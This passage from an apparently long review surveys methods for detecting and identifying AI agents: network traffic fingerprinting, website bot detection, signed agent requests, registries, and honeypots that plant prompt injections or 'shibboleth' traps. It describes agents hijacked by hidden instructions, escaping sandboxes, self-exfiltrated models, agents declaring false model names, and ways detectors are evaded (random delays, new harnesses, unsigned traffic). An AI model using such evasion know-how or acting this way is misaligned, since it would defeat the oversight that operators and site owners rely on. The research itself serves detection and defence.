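Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have customised for purposes such as drawing diagrams or finding research papers. They wrote 150 prompts for each GPT to trigger its special functions, and used a script to enter them in a browser. This produced 7,311 usable sessions. AgentPrint identified the GPT with an F1 score of 0.866, averaged over the 50. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score was 0.824 when the observer recorded only the traffic with ChatGPT and not the browser's other connections.

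These GPTs differ from the agents a company would most want to find. Their tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings contained mostly traffic between a browser and ChatGPT. A coding agent on a laptop also produces traffic from its own tools. Zhang and colleagues left out GPTs without special tools and discarded short text-only sessions. This probably made the task easier, since AgentPrint most often confused the general-purpose GPTs that remained.

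*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that aimed to identify the model instead. Each of ten models received 60 prompts 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. The classifier reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is recall averaged over the ten models, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the information was in bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. In a test with one interaction per model and prompt, burst measurements alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all 168 measurements.

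The ten models were small, with published weights, and Pouryousef and colleagues ran them on their own server. They did not test the large commercial models that many agents depend on. Each interaction was a single question and answer, with no agent loop.

The classifier could distinguish two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, almost perfectly. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint comes from the deployed system, including the model's later training and the software that streams its answers. If so, a fingerprint recorded at a developer's data centre might not match a self-exfiltrated copy of the same weights running on different software, though the researchers did not test this case.

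### Identifying the task

ANT is closer to the traffic of an unauthorized agent because the harness ran on the machine being recorded. Li and colleagues collected 3,114 runs of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code, using five combinations of harness and model. The runs covered 20 tasks in five scenarios: programming and data analysis, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse. Li and colleagues then tested 13 existing methods, five for classifying encrypted traffic and eight for recognising which website someone is visiting. They hid the network addresses so that the methods had to rely on the shape of the traffic.

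The best method identified the right scenario in 72.7% of runs and the worst in 43.1%. Always choosing the most common scenario would be right in about a third of runs. The methods often confused scientific questions with general ones, which is unsurprising because an agent searches, reads and summarises in both.

Recognising individual steps was harder. Li and colleagues divided the steps into 47 kinds, such as searching, writing code or installing software, and tested the eight website methods on them. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. The ten most common kinds accounted for more than 91% of every method's correct answers, so the methods mostly failed to recognise rare steps, which might interest an investigator most.

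Pouryousef and colleagues had better results with teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task. Their classifier identified the task with about 86% balanced accuracy, or 66.5% to 78% when given only one agent's traffic. But every agent used the same small model on a local server, which removed a source of variation that a real network would have.

### Malicious tasks that resemble ordinary work

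Li and colleagues also tested whether the 13 methods could separate malicious runs from benign ones. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but the test set contained 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also have been 90.4% accurate. One method, AWF, had exactly that accuracy and found three of the 20 malicious runs, so it must also have raised three false alarms. Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

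In each malicious run, an agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable website, wrote attack code, or tried to escape from a restricted programming environment. Four of the methods caught nearly all the website attacks but none of the other two kinds of run. An agent attacking a website scans it and sends it many unusual requests, which changes the traffic. An agent writing attack code exchanges text with a model and edits files, just as it would when writing harmless code. The difference is mainly in the text, which encryption hides.

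The same problem affects tool calls to MCP servers. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), attacks on these calls mostly change their content rather than the structure of the traffic, so detectors that ignore content are ineffective.

ANT's results don't fully support such a general conclusion, because some methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the website methods, found 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms. Four others did fairly well on all three kinds of attack. Li and colleagues suggest that malicious coding runs differ from normal ones because the agent repeatedly tries to get around restrictions, which leads to extra model calls and changes of strategy. Traffic may therefore contain traces of these attempts even if it contains none of the code.

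These scores may not be as good on unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues randomly split the runs of each task between training and test sets, so every method was tested on attacks it had already seen in other runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* recommends keeping whole tasks out of the training set for this reason. There were also only 20 malicious runs, so each one changes recall by five percentage points.

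### Whether an agent is allowed

ANT's labels record whether an agent's task is malicious, not whether the agent is authorized. An employee's use of an unapproved coding agent to fix a bug would therefore count as benign, while a security team's approved test of its own website would count as malicious.

As on the endpoint, a classifier can at most identify the agent, which the company can then check against a list of approved ones. This check again misses an approved agent that someone has hijacked. Sohail describes a company agent that follows instructions hidden in material it reads and sends confidential data out through its normal tools. Its connections would look the same as they did before the hijacking.

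### Is it an agent at all?

If an agent appears on no list, a company first needs to detect that an agent is there, and none of the three large experiments tested this. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the observer could already tell when someone began using an agent service, for instance from the provider's addresses. Every recording in the model experiment came from a known model, and every run in ANT came from an agent. The test sets included no video calls, software updates or package installers. When Canale and Soulis tried simple behavioural rules on a laptop, package installation was one of the ordinary activities wrongly flagged as agents.

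Sohail tested two standard security tools, Suricata and RITA, on eleven simulated traffic patterns covering human browsing, routine automation, malware and agent tool calls. Suricata compares traffic with a library of more than 44,000 rules. RITA looks for connections that recur at regular intervals, as they do when malware checks in with its operator. Neither tool flagged the agent traffic as suspicious. Sohail attributes RITA's result to the varying time a model takes to answer, which makes the intervals irregular.

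The RITA result is weak evidence because the tool also gave the simulated malware a score of zero. The one-minute recordings contained too few separate connections for its statistics, which may have affected the agent traffic's score too. The Suricata result is more informative. Sohail repeated the test with a gateway that decrypted the traffic, exposing tool names, commands and file paths. Suricata still raised no useful alerts, because none of its rules described dangerous agent tool calls. A company that decrypts its traffic would need to write new rules before it could benefit.

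### From the laboratory to an open network

Most of these tests were closed, meaning the classifier only had to choose among labels it had already learned. Zhang and colleagues tried to relax this restriction by adding 428 sessions from 166 unfamiliar GPTs, and AgentPrint's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.848. But their data contained about 17 sessions with known GPTs for every one with an unfamiliar GPT, whereas the agents of interest would be a small minority on an office network.

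Low base rates would also undermine the best results from ANT. Suppose that one agent session in a thousand is malicious. With Deep Fingerprinting's error rates in the test, only about 7% of its alerts would be real. Several other methods raised no false alarms, but 189 benign runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At that rate, only about 6% of alerts would be real, even if a method caught every malicious session.

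Changes in how people use a model or arrange their agents can affect recognition as much as new products do. Pouryousef and colleagues found that adding instructions around the prompts reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Increasing the number of candidate models to 20 had a smaller effect, with accuracy at 92.2%. Reorganising the agent teams caused the largest drop. A classifier identified the task 83% of the time when the arrangement stayed the same, but only 52% of the time when it was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams whose members communicated directly, or the other way round.

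A new harness could plausibly cause a similar drop, since it determines when the agent calls the model and which tools it uses. Li and colleagues did not test this by holding one of their harnesses out of training, although their dataset would allow it. Until someone does, a company should expect to record and label new examples whenever an important harness changes.

Real traffic is also harder to divide into sessions. ANT ran each task in its own virtual network, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed the observer could separate one interaction from another. On an employee's laptop, an agent may run alongside a browser, a backup program and a second agent.

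### Agents with local models

An agent whose model runs on the same machine sends no model traffic over the network, but its tools may still connect to the internet. When Li and colleagues removed all model calls from their recordings and retrained the eight website methods, accuracy at recognising the scenario fell by only 4.3 percentage points on average, to between 39% and 63%.

Research agents, which answer a question by reading many websites, are especially easy to recognise. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that such agents visited roughly 70 to 140 domains per query in a short time, whereas people browse more sporadically. A language model could often reconstruct what the user had asked from only the sequence of domains, the timing and the amount of data. Its reconstructions scored 0.77 out of 1 for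 matching the purpose of the original prompt, and 0.74 when the research agent used models with published weights instead of GPT-4.

Jeong and colleagues took many of their traces from the agents' own logs, which are cleaner than captured packets. They also assumed that domain names were visible, but a VPN hides them, as does encrypting both name lookups and the opening message of each connection. They measured what a known agent reveals about its user, but did not test whether a burst of visits distinguishes an agent from other automated software, such as a web crawler.

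If an agent uses a local model and only edits files and runs commands on its own machine, it produces no traffic for a network sensor to record. Finding it would require evidence from the endpoint.

### What the same methods reveal about lawful users

Much of this research studies attacks on privacy rather than ways to catch agents. Zhang, Jeong, Pouryousef and their colleagues all present their classifiers as tools for an eavesdropper, with the person using the agent as the victim. A company that used these methods to find unauthorized agents would gain the same insight into employees who use approved ones.

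Zhang and colleagues tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs they used. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs well suited to language models, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. With 11 groups, random guessing would achieve about 27%. For 49 real people, the result was 69.1%, but they chose GPTs from a list in a survey, and Zhang and colleagues simulated the errors that traffic analysis would add. Jeong and colleagues inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits from several browsing sessions by an agent working for a simulated user. They say internet providers, employers and governments are among those who could make such inferences, and that an observer might, for example, discover a search for reproductive health care.

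Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their work in this way. They argue that companies need a way to oversee agents without reading private content. Traffic analysis reveals less than a gateway that decrypts everything, but it can still expose an employee's medical question, which the employee may reasonably believe encryption has kept private.

Better protection for users would also make agents harder to detect. Some providers already group tokens and pad packets to a standard size, which hides the token lengths that Weiss and colleagues exploited. Pouryousef and colleagues call for research on defences that disguise the whole traffic pattern. If providers adopt such defences, a network sensor will have to rely more on destination addresses, which can't distinguish an agent from a chatbot at the same provider. A website that an agent visits would be affected much less,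 because it is one end of the encrypted connection and can read the agent's requests.

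## Telling agents from people on websites

Website owners can observe a visiting agent more closely than a network sensor can, because their site can run a script in the agent's browser that records every click and keystroke. They have long used such scripts to distinguish people from bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Most of their methods treat automation as a sign of abuse, but that assumption is less reliable now that people use agents to shop and book flights.

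### How bot detection works

The simplest clue is the visitor's network address. Requests from a data centre are more likely to be automated than requests from a home connection, and the operators of well-known bots often publish the addresses they use. But bot operators often rent their addresses from cloud companies, so a published address is weak evidence of who is running the bot (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*).

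Each request to a website also normally includes a line called the user agent, which names the browser or bot. Website owners publish a file called robots.txt that tells bots which pages they may visit. Both work only if the bot cooperates, since any program can copy a browser's user agent or ignore robots.txt. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block bots.

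A browser fingerprint is harder to fake consistently. A script on the page reads properties such as screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores, and the combination can identify a particular setup. Contradictions between properties can expose automation. For example, Kang and colleagues found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, contained combinations of header values that a real browser would not send. The opening message of the encrypted connection is another fingerprint, as on a company network.

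If a site still can't tell whether a visitor is a person, it can show a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Language models can now solve such puzzles. The remaining evidence is the visitor's behaviour, including how the pointer moves, how long each key stays down, and how fast the page scrolls.

### When a customer sends the agent

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains why checking user-agent strings and IP addresses often fails to detect browsing agents, which operate a web browser for their user. These agents use real browsers, so their user-agent strings look ordinary. Many run on the user's own laptop, so their IP address belongs to a home connection.

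AI agents may also be welcome. A shop that blocks every automated visitor now loses sales from agents buying for customers, but the same kind of agent can try stolen passwords or buy up scarce tickets to resell. The shop therefore can't decide whether to let a visitor in just by knowing it is an agent. The customer's consent isn't enough either, because permission has to come from the site's owner. To apply any rule about agents, the owner has to know which visitors are agents and, if the rule allows only some of them, whose they are.

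### How agents click and type

Wang and colleagues built a test website where visitors could book a flight, shop, and reply to a forum post. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made about 1,000 visits each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions. A classifier then labeled each session as human or as one of the seven agents.

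The classifier had an F1 score of 0.82 using 418 browser properties and above 0.999 using 50 measures of behaviour, and it made no mistakes using both. People moved the pointer in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked. Three agents pasted text instead of typing it. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, far less than the students did. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

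The browser properties were less useful because three agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same laptop. A person using that model of laptop might well have the same fingerprint. The experiment couldn't test this, since every student brought a different machine.

Accuracy fell on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, F1 scores were 0.63 to 0.80 with behaviour alone and 0.93 to 0.97 with browser properties added. But those properties mostly described the few machines on which the agents ran, so they would probably help less with agents on thousands of customers' laptops. With behaviour alone, the classifier also needed about three minutes to reach full accuracy, and by then most agents had finished their task. The combined classifier needed about one minute.

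The perfect score in recognizing people also comes from only about 109 student sessions, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 2.7%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real detections wherever agents are rare.

Kang and colleagues got similar results with six agents, 30 people and three conventional web crawlers (bots that follow links and copy pages). Behaviour on the page separated the agents from the people perfectly, but each agent made only 30 visits, always to the same seven pages. Network and header features easily identified the crawlers, which don't run page scripts. The same features didn't identify Gemini in any of its visits, because its connections and headers looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT. After three requests, when there was still little behaviour to analyse, the combined F1 score was only a little above 0.6.

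Commercial protection can lag well behind these experiments. Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking options in Cloudflare's free service and sent all seven agents back to the test site. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only the seventh, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

### Identifying the model from its actions

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a site has already recognised a visitor as an agent, and tries to identify the language model controlling it. The study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several with published weights. All of them used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and typing.

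The models worked on the live Wikipedia and Amazon websites. They answered 600 questions from two collections on Wikipedia, and looked for products matching 450 descriptions from two more collections on Amazon. Each model attempted each task once in a fresh browser, which comes to 14,700 sessions. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond. Lugoloobi and colleagues reduced each session to 41 numbers, in seven groups:

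| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Number of events | Clicks, scrolls, key presses, pages visited |
| Overall timing | Time before the first action; average and spread of the gaps between events |
| Timing by type of action | Gaps between clicks, between key presses, and between page changes |
| Scrolling | Average and greatest depth; changes of direction |
| Click positions | Spread across the screen; share of clicks that land on links |
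| Navigation | Use of the back button; actions per page; share of keys such as Enter or Tab |
| Leaving a page | How far down the agent had scrolled |

The researchers trained classifiers on half the tasks in each collection, used a quarter to choose settings, and tested on the last quarter. The best type of classifier averaged an F1 score of 73% to 79% across the 14 models, depending on the collection. Random guessing would score about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one collection. The weakest result was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a shopping collection.

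Most of the information came from timing, especially how long a model paused between actions and how much those pauses varied. Random delays sharply reduced accuracy, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions regained most of the lost accuracy by relying more on what the agent clicked and typed.

Pauses could reflect the computers running a model rather than the model itself. To check, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models on two different serving programs, trained a classifier on data from one program and tested it on data from the other. The classifier still scored 83% to 84%. They did not vary the chips or the distance to the server, either of which could matter more than the serving program.

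A site also needs a fairly long visit. The average F1 score was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for complete sessions.

### New tasks, sites and harnesses

The fingerprint a classifier learns depends heavily on the training setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured this by training and testing on different combinations of tasks, sites and harnesses. They used only six models to compare harnesses, so random guessing would be right more often in those comparisons.

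| Training sessions came from | F1 score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The same collection of tasks | 73–79% | 7% |
| Both collections on the same site | 71–81% | 7% |
| The other collection on the same site | 41–56% | 7% |
| The other site | 26–30% | 7% |
| The same harness | 80–83% | 17% |
| Both harnesses | 74–81% | 17% |
| The other harness | 10–21% | 17% |

Site owners can handle the first four rows by recording sessions of popular models on their own pages. The harness is a bigger obstacle. When the harness changed from Midscene.js to Browser Use, the classifier did about as well as guessing. It worked again only once its training set included sessions from the new harness, and nobody can collect those for a private harness they have never seen.

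Models missing from the training set were hard to recognise as new. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training and measured how often the classifier rated a session by that model as less familiar than a session by a model included in training. Chance would give 50%, and the classifier exceeded 60% for most models. Its best result was 84%, for GPT-5.4 on one collection. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, the rate was below 50% on three of the four collections.

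Because of these limits, the method would probably miss a self-exfiltrated model that used a new harness. It seems better suited to counting visits from well-known models. It could also harm lawful users, because a malicious site that knows which model is visiting can choose hidden instructions known to fool it. For this reason, Lugoloobi and colleagues present the method mainly as an attack.

### How an agent signs its requests

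Another approach is to let permitted agents prove who they are, so that a site has less guessing to do. The main proposal for websites is Web Bot Auth. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests, and uses a pair of linked keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. In Meunier and Major's draft, the process works as follows:

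1. The agent's operator publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed location on its own website.
2. Before each request, the agent makes a signature that covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the address of the directory. The signature also covers its own creation and expiry times and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
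4. The site fetches the directory, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key with that identifier.
5. The site checks the signature against the key and the request. The result is verified, invalid, or unverified if the site couldn't obtain the key.
6. The owner's own rules determine what happens next, such as allowing the request, limiting its rate or blocking it.

A program that copies another agent's name fails at step 5 because it lacks the private key. But Meunier and Major state that a valid signature proves only that someone holding the key signed the message. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that the site's owner has authorized the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and start again at another.

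The minimum signature covers the site but not the page or action. Anyone who intercepts it can attach it to other requests to the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Operators can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and request type.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the draft has no way to revoke one immediately. The operator can only remove the key from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. In the draft's example directory, sites may keep a copy for a day.

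### Identifiers for critical infrastructure

A Web Bot Auth signature normally identifies an organisation, not one of the thousands of agents it may be running. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a more detailed system for identifying agents in critical infrastructure, beginning with finance and healthcare. The system would have three parts: a lasting identifier for each agent, a description of the agent, and a registry that issues identifiers and can cancel them. The description could include the person responsible, the underlying model, the actions the agent may take, and any other agent that started it.

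In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent presents its identifier, and the insurer checks with a registry that it is valid. When the agent starts requesting a patient's old records, which its declared permissions don't cover, the insurer blocks it and contacts the hospital. The hospital finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. The identifier helps expose an approved agent that has gone wrong, which a list of approved software can't do.

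Mittelsteadt and colleagues chose these industries because attacks on them do serious damage, regulators already supervise them, and they are large enough to push agent companies into adopting a standard. The researchers expect voluntary adoption to be slow, so they suggest legal requirements or subsidies. Existing schemes can verify who issued an identifier, but they are not yet adequate because they verify much less reliably what an agent is allowed to do or what code it is running. Dozens of incompatible formats are also in development.

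### What a missing identifier reveals

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that once identifiers exist, their absence is informative, so defenders can look more closely at agents that lack one. Meunier and Major take nearly the opposite view, that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is automated.

How much a missing identifier reveals depends on how many lawful visitors also lack one. Suppose a service receives 10,000 visits from lawful agents and 10 from rogue agents that carry no identifier. If a share *a* of the lawful visits carry one, the rogue share of the unidentified visits is

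10 / (10 + 10,000(1 − *a*) + *H*),

where *H* is the number of visits by people. An interface built only for software has no human visitors, so *H* is 0. An ordinary website might have 90,000.

| Lawful agent visits with an identifier | Rogue share of unidentified visits, software-only interface | Rogue share of unidentified visits, ordinary website |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
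| 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 0.01% |

Identifiers would help little if only half of lawful agents adopted them. Even at 90% adoption, there would be a hundred innocent visits without identifiers for each rogue one. Adoption barely matters on an ordinary website, because people don't sign their requests, so the owner would first have to separate agents from people by their behaviour. If the site had 90,000 human visits, a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 900 of them as agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that identifiers work best on software interfaces and worst when an agent uses an ordinary browser session.

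They also expect benefits even if only a plurality of agents carry identifiers. This is plausible for tracking the agents that have one, as in the hospital example, but using missing identifiers to find rogue agents would require almost universal adoption. A bank could require identifiers from all agents at its software interface. That would keep some rogue agents out, but the rest would use the website or carry a valid identifier.

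Some unauthorized agents would have valid identifiers without forging them. An attacker can steal a key, hijack a legitimate agent, or rent a commercial browsing agent that signs its requests automatically. An unauthorized agent inside an AI company might use a browser that signs everything with the company's key. The signature wouldn't reveal that the agent was unauthorized, but the site's owner could use it to find out which company to contact. A self-exfiltrated model that had taken no keys would have no such signature to identify it.

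### Who signs today

Adoption is still too low for a missing signature to mean much. The *Web Bot Auth directory*, a documentation page from the web-analytics vendor Lumar, lists OpenAI as signing its agent traffic and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore as signing by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver or protect many websites, check the signatures. Google was experimenting with signing, according to a blog explainer, *web-bot-auth*. But Lumar describes the method as niche on the open web, and none of these sources gives the share of agent traffic that is signed.

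Even some prominent products don't take part. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as non-participants: Browser Use, Skyvern, Comet and OpenAI's own Atlas browser agent.

The standard is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in October 2025 and aimed to have specifications ready for final review by the end of April 2026. According to the revision history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group approved its first version only on 1 September.

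### Cloudflare and Perplexity

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, an AI search company, shows what signatures could and could not settle. According to Kang and colleagues, Cloudflare observed Perplexity getting around robots.txt by sending requests under the user agents of ordinary browsers. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells bot detection and helped write the Web Bot Auth draft.

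Part of the difficulty is deciding which rules apply. Perplexity has a declared bot, Perplexity-User, that fetches pages when a user's question calls for them. A site owner may regard this as crawling, while a user may see little difference from opening the page in a browser. Perplexity's Comet operates the user's own browser. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare blocked requests from Perplexity-User, but Comet completed every task from the laptop.

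If Perplexity signed all its traffic, sites could confirm which requests came from the company and apply their own rules to them. But they couldn't conclude from a missing signature that a request came from someone else. To attribute undeclared traffic to Perplexity, or to clear the company of it, an investigator would need other evidence, such as network addresses, browser fingerprints, or requests for pages that only one visitor had reason to visit.

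## Decoy servers that attract attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. The owner of a real website, by contrast, has to pick agents out from a much larger number of lawful visitors. The idea dates to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used bait to track a West German hacker, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. The decoy can be a whole server, a fake database, or just a fake password that raises an alarm when someone tries it.

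### Why decoys raise few false alarms

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect decoys inside a company's network to produce almost no false positives. In the earlier example of a company with ten rogue agents, an ordinary detector had a precision of about 9%. Suppose a decoy on the same network attracts four of the ten agents, and one clean machine touches it by accident, perhaps during an inventory scan. Four of the five alerts are then real, so precision is 80%. Recall is lower, at 40%, because a decoy detects only the agents that come across it.

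Scanners and password-guessing scripts constantly contact honeypots on the open internet. None of these visitors has permission, so the operator has to distinguish agents from scripts and people, and agents are again rare. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found eight possible agents, about one per million attempts. A test that mistook one script in 100,000 for an agent would have added about 80 false alarms to those eight. A useful test therefore has to depend on something that scripts almost never do.

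### Planted instructions and response times

Reworr and Volkov modified a standard decoy for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote servers. They planted instructions to language models, a technique called prompt injection, in the login message, in the output of common commands, and in files. One instruction described a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. Scripts ignore such text, but an agent reads it and may obey. If a visitor complied, the decoy displayed a question about the visitor's original instructions.

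A person could also comply, so the second test measured response time. In trials, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts replied as fast as the agents, so response time could rule out people but not scripts.

The decoy ran on ten network addresses for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight followed a planted instruction, which marked them as potential agents. One passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

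In December 2025, the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents, and 3 that had passed both tests. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million attempts by early 2026, but still only 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents.

The 1.7-second threshold may not suit newer agents. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a decoy MCP server that Amazon set up with fake tools that appeared to give access to cloud credentials. An agent picked out the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, an average of one every eight seconds. The agent may have spent some of that time waiting for commands to finish, but its average pace is closer to that of the session Reworr and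 Volkov attributed to a person than to that of their test agents.

### How a shibboleth trap works

Many newer models recognise planted instructions, so *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents traps that don't use such instructions. In a shibboleth trap, the agent must take an action that reveals information about it to get something it is already trying to get. The name comes from the Book of Judges, in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed who they were. The traps are meant to identify an attacker's model and harness using only the requests and commands that reach the decoy, so that defenders can track their use across attacks.

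One trap is a fake MCP server that holds access keys for electricity substations. It works as follows:

1. The agent opens a session, which requires it to name its model.
2. It requests the keys for one substation.
3. The server asks for three pieces of writing, one at a time: a log entry, a risk assessment, and a note on how to undo the change. It rejects very short or repeated texts.
4. After accepting the third text, the server releases the fake keys.

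These steps resemble the paperwork that many companies require before changing an important system.

### How much a gate reveals

Pasquini and colleagues use the term "gate" for each point where the agent has to supply something. How much the agent reveals depends on the gate. It reveals little by opening a public page and more by inventing a person to fill in a registration form.

Let *c* be a configuration, meaning a particular model and harness, and let *g*(*c*) be the probability distribution of what that configuration enters at gate *g*. The gate's discriminative power is

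δ(*g*) = E[TV(*g*(*c*), *g*(*c*′))],

where E is the average over pairs of different configurations *c* and *c*′. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

with the sum taken over all possible inputs *x*.

Suppose a login gate accepts two usernames, "root" and "admin". Three configurations choose "root" 90%, 70% and 40% of the time. The distance between the first two is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2. The other two distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so δ, the average of all three, is about 0.33.

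These distances limit how well anyone can identify the visitor. If two configurations are equally likely, the best possible guess from one input is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, which is 60% for the first pair and 75% for the most different pair. δ ranges from 0, when all configurations enter the same thing and the gate is useless, to 1, when their inputs never overlap and a single input identifies the visitor.

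Pasquini and colleagues estimate δ by experiment because real agents can enter too many different inputs for an exact calculation. Claude Opus 5 designs a trap, and five models attack it three times each. Another agent then tries to sort the recordings by attacker without being told which model made each one. The researchers also ask each attacking agent whether it suspected a decoy, and a further agent uses the results to improve the trap.

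### Asking for the model's name

A declarative gate prompts the agent to state its identity as part of a protocol. Pasquini and colleagues tested such gates on three traps: the MCP server, an SSH server, and a change-approval desk that uses A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs.

The agents also gave false names in 32% of runs, mostly those of retired models. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six older models' names before its own. Grok 4.6 opened or tried to open 123 sessions under 69 different strings and sent its true name only once. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the old names are common in training data, or that some models learned them from other models' output.

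Taking the first name an agent gives would identify the right model in 76% of runs. This rises to 89% if the defender takes the first name that has the right format, belongs to a language model, and is not on a list of names that agents commonly borrow. The MCP and A2A traps also reject listed names and prompt the agent again. Declarative gates can identify models that the defender has never seen, provided the agent answers truthfully.

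### Recognising a model by its writing

A behavioural gate obtains evidence without asking for a name. The substation trap's writing tasks are behavioural gates because models differ in wording, organisation and the details they include. A classifier compares the texts in four steps:

1. Collect everything the agent wrote freely, leaving out fixed protocol text and identifiers.
2. Count the sequences of two to five characters in each text, giving less weight to sequences that are common everywhere.
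3. Average the counts over all the texts to get one fingerprint for the attack.
4. Compare it with the average fingerprint of each known model and choose the closest.

Adding a new model to the classifier takes only a few recorded attacks and no retraining. Pasquini and colleagues also tried more complex methods, which did no better on familiar models and did worse on new ones.

### Recognising a harness by its habits

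The harness has little effect on what a model writes, so identifying it requires different gates. Pasquini and colleagues built a fake controller that installs software on a fleet of machines, with three probes for habits of the harness:

- **Hidden secrets.** A log leaks three credentials: a password inside a web address, a two-part token and a three-part token. Some harnesses mask part of a credential before the model reads it. Hermes Agent masks both tokens, OpenClaw masks the password and the three-part token, and OpenCode and Claude Code mask none of them.
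- **Time limits.** The controller delays one reply for 150 seconds. Harnesses differ in whether and when they end the request, or leave it running and let the model continue.
- **Parallel work.** The agent has to check several machines. Some harnesses run such checks at the same time and others run them one after another.

Each observation rules out some harnesses. For example, if an agent logs in with the complete three-part token, it is not running on Hermes Agent or OpenClaw, because either would have masked the token. That leaves OpenCode and Claude Code, which the other probes can tell apart. The rules cover the default settings of about twenty harnesses, so they can sometimes be used to identify one that has never attacked the trap before.

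### How accurate the traps were

Fifteen models attacked the traps that identify which model is attacking. Most ran in Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, while Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. Each run had one of seven goals, such as finding vulnerabilities, collecting credentials, or getting in without being noticed. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of runs in which the first guess was the correct model. Random guessing would score about 7%.

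| Evidence used | MCP server | A2A desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
| Writing, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Writing, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Both, familiar tasks and harnesses | 91% | 92% |
| Both, unfamiliar task | 91% | 92% |
| Both, unfamiliar harness | 90% | 92% |

Combined accuracy was 90 to 92% on both traps, mostly because agents declared their model's name. These figures therefore mainly show how readily agents name their model when nobody has told them not to. The agents' writing helped most with models that were named less often, such as Hy3, for which it raised accuracy over all the traps from 69% to 79%.

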